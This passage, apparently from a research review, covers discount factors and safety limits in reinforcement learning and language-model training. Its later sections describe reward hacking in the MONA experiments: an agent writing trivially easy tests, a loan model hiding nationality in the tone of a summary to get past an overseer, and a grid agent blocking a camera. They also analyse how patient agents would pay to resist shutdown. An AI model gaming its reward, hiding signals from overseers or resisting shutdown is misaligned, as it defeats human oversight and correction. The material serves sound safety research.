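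Raising γ above about 0.9961 puts these two plans in the right order, but that value is too low if the later failure comes at step 2,000 instead. Any discount factor below 1 gives the wrong order if the later failure comes late enough. Palasamudram and colleagues report a related theorem by Alur and his co-authors that no general way of translating the goal of reaching a target into discounted rewards preserves the best policies, or even nearly best ones.

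One response is to solve a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. In a finite system, the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, but an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't tell when γ is close enough.

Robotics researchers often use a different substitute, based on a safety margin g that is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. The aim is to find the lowest margin the system will ever reach. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), the undiscounted equation for this quantity doesn't contract either, so Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version. In terms of the safety margin, it reads

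V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), V(s′)}

This equation has a single solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. At a fixed γ, however, a state can have a positive value even if a distant crash is unavoidable. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash T steps ahead and −1 afterwards, the solution is V = 1 − 2γ^T. At γ = 0.99, this is positive for every crash at least 69 steps away, so the agent would classify the state as safe. At γ = 0.9999, the agent would make the same mistake for crashes at least about 6,900 steps away.

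*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes discounted formulations that contract without changing which states count as safe. A simple way to do this is to multiply the margin at step t by γ^t and take the lowest result. Discounting changes the size of each margin but not its sign, so the lowest value is negative exactly when a failure lies ahead. In practice, however, a neural network could easily confuse the value of a distant failure with zero. At γ = 0.99, a crash 1,000 steps away gives a value of about −0.00004.

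Discounted values can therefore show whether an event is possible without giving its correct probability. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for reaching a safe set, showing that a policy's discounted value is positive exactly when its undiscounted value is positive. This is enough to determine whether the policy can succeed, but not whether it meets a 5% risk limit.

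### One value for reward and safety

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines the discounted safety equation with reward. Leaving out the disturbances that the paper also includes, the joint value Q of an action is

Q = (1 − γ) min{r, g} + γ min{r + E[best next Q], Q_safe}

where Q_safe is the safety value of the agent's own policy. Safety acts as a cap on the value of future reward. If an action has high reward but a low safety value, the extra reward doesn't raise Q, so the agent has a reason to choose a safer action.

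The safety equation contracts when the policy is fixed, and the joint equation contracts when the safety value is fixed, but the two together may not contract. If two actions have almost the same Q but only one is safe, a tiny change in Q can switch the agent's choice and make its safety value jump. The agent therefore updates its safety estimates quickly and its joint estimates slowly, so that the safety estimates can adjust to each change of policy. The paper proves that this process converges for systems with finitely many states and actions, though possibly to a set of solutions rather than a single one.

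Discounting still affects safety despite the proof, because reward and safety have the same γ and the paper identifies the set of safe states only in the limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the safety value could still fail to reflect a crash 69 steps away. The designer also has to scale reward and the safety margin sensibly, because the cap compares them directly. In simulated control tasks, the trained agents had almost no safety violations, which shows that the method can work where danger develops quickly enough for the chosen γ.

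### Why finite data are not enough

With a stronger kind of guarantee, the designer would know when learning can stop. An algorithm is called probably approximately correct (PAC) if it has a high probability of finding a nearly best policy after a number of samples fixed in advance. This number may depend on the size of the system and the desired accuracy, but not on the unknown probabilities.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "the machine never fails" or "the robot eventually reaches the exit". They prove that a PAC guarantee is possible for such a goal if and only if a fixed, finite number of steps always settles whether the agent has met it. A guarantee is therefore possible for "no wreck in the first 1,000 steps" but not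 for "no wreck ever".

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Alur et al., proves the negative result for safety goals and explains why it holds. A tiny change in a transition probability can completely change the chance of staying safe forever without changing the agent's data.

Suppose the factory machine can do two jobs. One never damages it, and the other has a one in 100 million chance of wrecking it each time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After a million simulated trials of each job, there is a 99% chance that the agent has seen no wreck and so has no basis for choosing between them. Overall, for at least one of the two possible answers to which job is dangerous, the agent will choose the dangerous job with a probability of at least 49.5%. If the machine does that job forever, a wreck is certain. More trials would solve this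 case, but for any fixed number of trials there is a smaller hazard that causes the same problem.

The theorem doesn't rule out convergence in the long run. Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that, with probability 1, eventually produces only optimal policies. It works in stages and assumes at stage k that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2^k. Once this bound is low enough, the errors become small and rare, and only finitely many stages fail. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that point. Chang and Bansal's method has the same limitation, since its convergence guarantee doesn't specify how many samples are enough.

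### Knowledge that makes learning possible

If the agent knows the smallest transition probability in the system, it can decide whether an apparently safe group of states has a leak. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least one in 1,000. If safe work could cause a wreck, 4,600 trials would produce one with 99% probability, so the agent can treat the job as safe if no wreck appears. With a minimum probability of one in 100 million, it would need about 460 million trials. Palasamudram and colleagues list other facts that would help in a similar way, such as the system's mixing time, which measures how quickly it forgets its starting state. The bounds B and H in the simulator method also provide this kind of knowledge, because a very small hazard would make both of them very large.

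A finite mission also makes learning possible. If the machine runs for only 1,000 steps, a hazard of one in 100 million per step adds at most 0.001 percentage points of risk, and the agent can ignore it. Longer missions require more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has at most a 5% chance of wrecking a machine during its lifetime, an engineer who relies on test runs alone needs 59 full lifetimes without a wreck.

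Knowledge of how the system works can replace much of this testing. An engineer may know that a stopped machine can't explode, which no number of uneventful trials could establish. Wu and his co-authors use knowledge in the same way when they assume a known range of disturbances.

All these guarantees depend on the assumptions being true. Suppose a designer sets the minimum probability at 0.001, but safe work has a hidden 0.00001 chance of a wreck on each trial. In 4,600 trials, the agent has only a 4.5% chance of seeing a wreck. It will probably conclude that the job carries no risk and repeat it forever, which makes an eventual wreck certain.

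## Discounted training and undiscounted safety tests in deep reinforcement learning

Most researchers who train agents with neural networks discount future costs, partly because undiscounted predictions are hard to learn. When they test the finished agent, they add up its costs without discounting, so the test uses a different measure of safety from the one used in training.

### A limit of 25

Many of the tests are modeled on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for agents that must respect safety constraints. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a typical task, a small robot drives to a goal across a floor with several hazard zones. In the version that Lim and Yoo use in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends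 inside a hazard. In the running tasks of a successor suite, Safety-Gymnasium, the cost is 1 for every step above a speed limit. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on its total cost is 25.

The limit applies to the average over many episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a constraint and notes that individual episodes can still exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports that on one navigation task, agents trained with CPO had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. The total also doesn't show whether the costs come singly or in one long run, so *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes also measuring the longest run of steps with a cost.

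A limit of 25 on average cost is thus much weaker than a limit on the chance of catastrophe, but both are undiscounted. Papers often test a different constraint from the one they define. *CSPO* (2026), for example, defines a limit on discounted cost but plots the cost of whole episodes against it. The same mismatch occurs outside safety. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, note that researchers commonly train simulated walking robots on discounted reward and always test them on undiscounted reward.

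### One training update

The table shows one typical update of a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ during training, and the test that comes afterwards. V_c is the cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from each state. The advantages A_r and A_c are how much more reward and cost, respectively, an action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour.

| Stage | Calculation | Sum of costs |
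|---|---|---|
| Run the policy | C = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_999 for each episode | Undiscounted |
| Adjust the price | λ ← max(0, λ + α(mean C − 25)) | Undiscounted |
| Train the critic | Move V_c(s_t) towards c_t + γ_c V_c(s_(t+1)) | Discounted |
| Credit each action | A_c = c_t + γ_c V_c(s_(t+1)) − V_c(s_t) | Discounted |
| Change the policy | Favour actions with a high A_r − λA_c | Discounted, times λ |
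| Test the result | Mean C over new episodes | Undiscounted |

The penalty weight responds to the total harm that the test will measure, but it only sets how much harm matters overall. To learn which actions caused the harm, the agent relies on the critic, which discounts later harm. At γ_c = 0.99, harm counts against an earlier action at 90% of its full value after ten steps, 37% after 100, 5% after 300 and 0.7% after 500.

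In theory, a discounted objective gives step t a weight of γ^t, but most implementations weight all recorded steps equally when they update the policy. They therefore discount a harm by the delay between it and the action that led to it, regardless of when in the episode it occurs. If a robot turns toward a hazard at step 899 and enters it at step 900, the algorithm counts almost the full harm against the turn. An agent trained this way has no general incentive to delay its violations until the end of the episode.

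A higher penalty weight λ can make up for the discount on delayed harm, but it also increases the penalty for immediate harm. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and causes ten units of cost 300 steps later, while another earns 1.5 and causes one unit of cost at once. At γ_c = 0.99, the first action's ten units are discounted to 0.49. If λ is 1.8, the agent takes the first action and rejects the second, although the second earns more and does a tenth of the harm. Once λ is above about 2.04, the agent rejects both. It may then pass the safety test, but it gives up reward that the limit would have allowed.

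Some methods never use the undiscounted total in the update. Tetteh and Fleming's own method fixes λ by hand for each task, partly because an adjustable λ gave poor results in a trial run. Its agents learn about cost only through critics with γ_c = 0.99. Those critics continue their predictions past the time limit at step 1,000, so they can penalize an agent near the end of an episode for harm that the test will never count.

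### Moving the limit to a discounted scale

A designer could remove the mismatch by discounting the limit as well. Lim and Yoo stress that the limit has to be on the same scale as the cost it restricts, and note that many tasks state it as an undiscounted total. If costs fall evenly, an undiscounted limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows 0.025 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discount weights over those steps add up to almost exactly 100, so the discounted limit is about 2.5.

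The next table shows what happens when they don't. The last column averages the discounted future cost over all 1,000 steps of the episode, assuming perfect predictions and no cost after it ends.

| Steps with a cost of 1 | Total | Discounted from the start | Average discounted future cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 25 | 25 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Each step with probability 2.5% | 25 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| The last 25 | 25 | 0.001 | 2.5 |
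| All of the second half | 500 | 0.65 | 49.9 |
| Each step with probability 25% | 250 | 25 | 22.5 |

An agent that violates the rule at every step of the second half has 20 times the permitted total, but its discounted cost is about a quarter of the converted limit. An agent that uses its 25 permitted violations at the start has a discounted cost nine times the converted limit. In the last row, the costs are discounted but the limit is not converted, so an agent can have a total of 250 and still meet a limit of 25.

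Averaging the predictions over the whole episode fixes the problem with late costs, because a cost at step 700 affects the predictions from hundreds of earlier steps. It creates a smaller problem with early costs, since a cost at step 5 has only a few steps before it and hardly affects the average.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out a safe conversion for a limit δ on the probability of any unsafe step in an episode. Numbering the steps from 0 to T, it gives each one an allowance of δ/(T + 1) and requires the discounted sum of violations to stay within the discounted sum of allowances. Without discounting, this ensures that the probability stays below δ. With discounting it may not, though the possible excess shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. To restore the guarantee, the designer can reduce the allowance to

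δ γ^T (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^(T+1))

which in effect assumes that every violation comes at the last step. Over 1,000 steps, the correction reduces a 5% limit to 2.9% at γ = 0.999 and to about 0.002% at γ = 0.99. Few agents could earn much under the second limit, so a designer with a short effective horizon has to choose between a guarantee and a usable policy.

Lim and Yoo compare two ways of estimating cost during training. They run thousands of simulations in parallel for only ten steps per update, so often no episode finishes in time to give a total cost. They start groups of simulations at different points in the episode and either add up the sampled costs or average the critic's predictions, with the cost limit on the matching scale. Both estimates include a safety margin for sampling error. In tests on two navigation tasks, each with three numbers of simulations, agents trained with the sampled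 costs had an average cost below 25 in all six cases. Agents trained with the critic's predictions did so in three, and their highest average was 26.9.

The result favours measuring cost directly, but it doesn't show that discounting caused the difference. Lim and Yoo attribute the excess to errors in the critic, which their safety margin doesn't cover.

### Changing the discount on cost

In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare discounted and undiscounted cost limits. Their agents learn only from recorded runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. The cost at each step is the total torque on the robot's joints, a proxy for motor wear. Zhang and colleagues consider the undiscounted limit (γ_c = 1) more practical here, because a given torque causes the same wear whenever it occurs.

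The experiments test two existing methods based on Q-learning. BCQ-L adds an adjustable penalty to a standard method, while CPQ builds a cost constraint into its value estimates. At γ_c = 1, both exceed the limit on all three datasets. At γ_c = 0.99, BCQ-L also exceeds it on all three, while CPQ clearly exceeds it on one, exceeds it by 0.2% on another and stays within it on the third.

The limits differ too. The discounted limit is 400, while the undiscounted one is 4,490 on the first dataset and 4,300 on the others. One way to adjust for this is to compare each method's cost with that of an agent that ignores the limit. The next table gives each method's reduction in cost as a percentage of the reduction needed to meet the limit, so a method needs at least 100% to comply.

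| Dataset | BCQ-L, γ_c = 0.99 | BCQ-L, γ_c = 1 | CPQ, γ_c = 0.99 | CPQ, γ_c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48% | 5% | 98% | −39% |
| Medium-replay | 51% | 3% | 73% | 27% |
| Medium-expert | 16% | 6% | 120% | 61% |

Both methods do worse without discounting on every dataset. On the medium dataset, CPQ even uses more torque than the agent with no limit. Some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, and the limits still aren't equally strict. Even so, the pattern supports Zhang and colleagues' view that Q-learning becomes unstable at γ_c = 1.

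SaFormer, the paper's own method, meets every limit in this comparison. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to propose several actions based on the remaining budget. A second network predicts the future cost of each action, and the agent discards those that would exceed the budget. The second network learns from the recorded totals instead of its own predictions for the next step, which avoids the cause of instability in undiscounted Q-learning. But joint torque is an immediate and fairly steady cost, so the experiment provides little evidence about delayed harm.

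Standard training can work with undiscounted costs. Tangri and Calliess define their problem with both discount factors below 1, but train their agents with γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 1, which finite episodes allow. They require that at most 2% of episodes exceed a cost limit. Over 30 training runs per task, their method had violation rates of 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% on three tasks, and at least 87% of the runs on each task met the requirement. The added safety came with much lower reward on a walking task with a limited battery, where their agents earned an average of 81, compared with 203 for a version of CPO that exceeded the limit in 3% of episodes. Since every method in the study used γ_c = 1, the results don't show what effect discounting the costs would have had.

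Dropping the discount means losing CPO's bound on how far one update can push cost above its limit, which contains the factor 1/(1 − γ_c)². In practice this is a very small loss. With Tangri and Calliess's settings and γ_c = 0.99, the bound would multiply the largest expected cost advantage by about 1,400. If that advantage is only 0.1, the bound allows cost to exceed its limit by 140, which would offer little protection when the limit is 25.

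Zhang and Ross prove a finite bound for average costs and use it to adapt CPO. Their method came two years before the similar one that Agnihotri calls the first practical method. They test it on three simulated robots with a limit of 2.0 on average speed, and report that the agents perform well within the limit. They compare these agents only with unconstrained ones, so the test doesn't measure the effect of discounting cost either.

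### Evidence from reward and from reaching a goal

Zhang and Ross varied the discount on reward. They trained simulated robots to run as fast as possible without falling, using TRPO, a standard method that limits the size of each policy change, and a version of it that maximises average reward. They scored both methods on undiscounted reward. On Humanoid, the hardest task, the average-reward version scored 50% higher in 1,000-step tests and 913% higher in 10,000-step tests than TRPO with its best discount factor.

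The discounted agents tended to fall. In ten runs of up to 10,000 steps, half lasted no more than about 450 steps and the longest lasted 4,806. All ten average-reward agents completed all 10,000 steps. In the discounted method's best run, the agent started faster than the average-reward agent but moved more erratically before it fell.

Raising the discount factor didn't reliably help. On Humanoid, TRPO did best with a factor of 0.95, an effective horizon of only 20 steps. Higher factors add noise that can outweigh the benefit of a longer horizon, and the same may be true of γ_c.

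*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the error that discounting introduces into the estimated probability of reaching a goal safely. On Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the discounted estimate is too low, and a correction factor brings it much closer to the true probability. On other tasks, agents with the correction had lower cumulative costs and still reached the goal often enough.

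An agent becomes too cautious if it underestimates its chance of success and too bold if it underestimates its chance of failure. *Recovery RL* could underestimate failure because it uses a discounted estimate of risk to decide when a backup policy should take over. At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 160 steps has an estimated risk of only 20%. That does little harm if the backup policy needs 20 steps to avoid the crash, but if it needs 300, it may take over too late.

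### What no experiment has isolated

None of these experiments changes only the cost discount factor. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they test only two values and change the limit at the same time. Experiments that isolate this factor may exist, but they are evidently rare. Researchers more often vary the limit, as *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does on two navigation tasks.

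These studies therefore did not test whether agents neglect delayed harm, whether the penalty weight on cost rises to compensate, or whether agents then become too cautious about immediate harm, as predicted. The standard tasks are poorly suited to such tests because a robot usually incurs a cost soon after the decision that caused it. Tetteh and Fleming's method, which uses discounted critics and a fixed penalty weight, kept even the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit in every run on three of four running tasks. This suggests that discounting does little damage when harm is immediate.

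The method failed on all four navigation tasks, as did the two standard methods it was compared with. A separate test on one of the simpler navigation tasks used four versions of an agent that tracks its remaining undiscounted budget, as in Sauté RL. None brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. Discounting may have contributed, since an agent 300 steps from exhausting its budget gives the penalty only 5% of its full weight. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the agents may also have failed because the hazards lie where the robot needs to go.

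No study has directly tested whether a discounted limit makes agents defer harm, either. Tetteh and Fleming recorded when costs arose in 40 episodes per task, and in the worst navigation episodes the violations were spread over much of the episode. But those agents had no limit discounted from the start, so theory does not predict that they would defer harm.

A direct experiment would use a task with an adjustable delay between an unsafe action and its cost. Researchers could train the same algorithm with cost discounts of γ_c = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1, keeping the reward discount and the undiscounted cost limit fixed, and record the penalty weight and when costs occur. For a delay of 10 steps, the penalty weight needed to deter the action should be about 1.1 times as high at γ_c = 0.99 as at γ_c = 1. For a delay of 500 steps, it should be about 150 times as high.

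## What this means for agents that work for a long time

The simulated robots usually learned with a discount on later steps, but language models, which now run agents that work on software for hours, usually learn without one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. In many set-ups, the model gets a single reward when it finishes its response. Without a discount, a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens (short pieces of text) as after 50,000.

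### How training puts a price on time

Long responses take a lot of compute to produce, so designers often penalize length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. This is almost the same as discounting when the answer's length L is small compared with the effective horizon, because γ^L is then close to 1 − (1 − γ)L. The table compares a penalty of 0.00005 per token with a discount factor of 0.99995 and a cutoff at 16,000 tokens.

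| Length of a correct answer | Penalty | Discount | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

A cutoff works as a deadline, so the model loses the whole reward if it finishes late but gains nothing by finishing early. Some designers penalise late answers more than wrong ones. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a response over the limit earns −1. Not every length penalty favours speed. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, penalised the distance from a target length, so a response 1,000 tokens too short lost as much as one 1,000 tokens too long.

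*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty for every step can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a model that gives up at once loses almost no reward, while one that fails after a long attempt loses a lot. Discounting a reward that is never negative doesn't create this incentive, but it does shorten the horizon. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts only reasoning tokens and gives a bound on how close to 1 the discount factor must be to preserve accuracy.

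In two papers, agents took fewer steps when later rewards were discounted more heavily. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, learning after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With lower discount factors, it used fewer turns, close to the roughly 5.6 that the paper gives for repeatedly halving the range. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), agents took more steps on average in every environment as the factor rose from 0.5 to 1, and near 1 they gathered redundant information before acting.

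A length penalty can recreate the central problem within one task, because it reduces the value of slow work while harm keeps its full weight. Suppose a coding agent can use 2,000 tokens to check a command before running it, which lowers the chance of serious damage from 0.5% to 0.1%. At a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the check lowers the reward by 0.1. If serious damage carries a penalty of λ, the check reduces the expected penalty by 0.004λ, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 25. If training doesn't penalize damage, the agent has a reason to skip the check.

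The end of the episode matters even more for harm that happens late, because training gives no weight to anything after it. If an agent's code passes its tests but deletes a customer's records six months later, the agent gets the same reward as it would for code that never fails, unless whoever scores the work foresees the failure.

### Limits on a single response

Researchers have trained language models under explicit limits on harm since Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores that predict human preferences. Safe RLHF uses two scores, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harmfulness, and solves

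maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is a prompt and y the model's response. The algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, as in the robot experiments.

Each response has a cost, and the limit applies to the average cost over responses. Because the costs are scores and can be negative, the limit doesn't cap the probability of a harmful response. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 7 average −0.2, which meets a limit of zero.

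Later methods enforce the limit differently, but none carries an allowance from one response to the next. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test meant to ensure, with high confidence, that the trained model meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response. The same paper describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, which could stop harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost still applies to a single response.

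The limits can make a model less harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares trained models with the model they started from. Judges preferred the Safe RLHF model for harmlessness 76.5% of the time, the paper's own model 82.1%, and a model trained on helpfulness alone 60.7%. The helpfulness-only model also scored lower on helpfulness than the other two. The paper explains that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in conversation. These results may not carry over to an agent that can finish sooner by skipping a check, because the two goals conflict there.

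### From one task to a deployment

Suppose a designer limits the chance of catastrophe to 0.01% per task. If the tasks are independent and each carries the full 0.01% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a deployment of n tasks is 1 − 0.9999^n.

| Tasks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the risk over 10,000 tasks below 5%, the designer must limit each task to about 0.0005%, or one in 195,000.

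The tasks may not be independent, since one model does them all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks, and otherwise it never causes one. The average risk per task is still 0.01%, but the risk over 10,000 tasks is only about 1%. A limit on the risk per task therefore only guarantees that the risk of a deployment is no higher than the sum of the risks of its tasks, which here is 100%.

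Tests can't easily establish such low rates. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.01% per task, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a catastrophe. Supporting the 5% limit over 10,000 tasks takes about 584,000, which is the same 59 lifetimes without a catastrophe that a machine would need. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, doesn't report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more tasks, and that broken tasks would distort the result more. A test for failures a hundred times rarer would be even more sensitive to broken tasks.

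Language models typically give every action some positive probability, which adds a theoretical difficulty. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) shows that the states the process keeps returning to, and those it eventually leaves for good, are the same under every such policy. If a finite system has a permanent catastrophe that some sequence of actions can reach from every other state, any of these policies, run unchanged forever, is certain to reach it. That may take longer than the age of the universe, so the result matters less than the hazard per task. But training alone can't reduce the hazard to exactly zero, whereas a rule outside the model can do so for the actions it covers. For example, constrained decoding, described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, blocks forbidden tokens before the model can choose them.

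### When tasks get longer

A limit per task also depends on what counts as a task. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

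The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Horizons in ordinary work may also be much shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that at 80% success, projections from METR's data are 33 times the horizon OpenAI sees internally and 41 times Google's.

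If the hazard is 0.01% per hour of work, measured by how long a person would take, a one-hour task carries a risk of 0.01% and a 27-hour task about 0.27%. Keeping the longer task within a 0.01% limit would require an hourly hazard about 27 times lower. But if someone split the job into 27 one-hour tasks, each with its own 0.01% limit, the total permitted risk would rise to about 0.27% even though the work was the same. A limit on the whole deployment avoids this because it stays the same however the job is divided.

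These are calculations, and METR's time horizons measure whether models succeed at tasks, not whether they cause harm. A model that fails half of its 27-hour tasks may cause no harm in nearly all of those failures.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Longer tasks also give an agent more room to prepare something at one step that pays off at a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study this danger in the form of reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a second reward for how much the action seems likely to help later:

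reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must base the approval on a prediction, not on what happens. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence its later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by misleading the overseer about a single action.

They tested the method in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary training and for MONA:

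- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan decisions.** A model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Changing the nationality sharply reduced its score but made little difference to the MONA agent's.
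- **A grid with a camera.** An agent could earn a second reward by blocking the camera that ended the task after the first. The fully short-sighted agent didn't do this, but agents with longer horizons did.

A horizon can also be too short. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's approval in the grid, the agent needed a longer one to do the task at all. Even with heavy noise, the agent still performed well without the hack at some intermediate horizon.

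The source of the approval was critical. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the job, the result was scored, and that score was the approval. The hidden signals returned because the agent learned to influence the copy's decision.

MONA can't prevent a hack that needs only one step, such as code that prints the expected test results. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough, but they expect it may be needed once AI systems can regularly outwit their monitors.

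A designer who also wants a lifetime limit on catastrophe has to build that limit into the overseer's approval. With a discount factor of 0, an action that causes a disaster 500 steps later receives no penalty from the disaster itself. The overseer would have to estimate each action's effect on lifetime risk and subtract it from the approval without discounting. Harm the overseer can't foresee would go unpenalized, although the agent would have no incentive to plan it.

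### Patience and shutdown

Philosophers have studied patience through the shutdown problem, the task of designing useful agents that shut down on request and don't interfere with the request. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that more patient agents will give up more to control whether they are shut down. In his example, an agent that wants to discover facts would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It will therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 at the second. An agent that discounts exponentially has this preference if its discount factor is above 50/101, or about 0.495.

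The theorem assumes that the agent can rank all outcomes consistently and that the ranking doesn't change with the options available. It also applies to agents that prefer to be shut down, which will make sacrifices to bring that about. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient and finds the idea promising, but he notes that a very impatient agent is of little use. The question for him is whether people can ensure that interference requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

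Impatience also reduces what an agent would lose in a catastrophe, as it did for the factory machine. If an agent earns 1 per step until a shutdown or a catastrophe, its future work is worth γ/(1 − γ). The agent would give up at most that much reward now to prevent an otherwise certain shutdown, and the same value determines how much risk of catastrophe it would accept for one extra unit of reward.

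| Discount factor | Most it would pay to stay on | Highest risk it would accept to earn 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.1% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is easy to keep under control, but it would accept an 11% chance of disaster for a small gain.

A defender of impatience can reply that the last column offers protection only when the catastrophe also ends the agent's reward. If it harmed people but left the agent running, even a very patient agent would lose nothing. A lifetime limit caps the risk however little the agent has at stake. A critic can answer that limits rely on estimates of risk, which can be wrong. An agent with a stake in the future has another reason to avoid disasters, even ones the designer overlooked. How much this helps depends on whether the events that harm people would also reduce the agent's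 reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that patience leads to dangerous resistance. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about the consequences should take it seriously. If continued work is worth 99 to the agent and a catastrophe is a loss of 10,000, the agent should agree to stop once the request raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. But this argument also depends on discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a catastrophe 500 steps away counts as a loss of only about 66, so the agent would keep working even if the catastrophe were certain. The agent will respond reliably to such warnings only if it doesn't discount later harm.

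Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They take a reward function that favours shutdown and swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. If the discount factor is high enough, the agent then prefers to stay on. There can be many such states, so if training leaves all these reward functions equally likely, most of them favour staying on. Thorstad objects to the assumption that they are equally likely, because models carry lessons from familiar situations to new ones.

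Another option is to remove the agent's preference for a longer life without making it impatient. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever run they got. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both goals. But he argues that such an agent still picks the short run half the time, even when the long one would do far more good.

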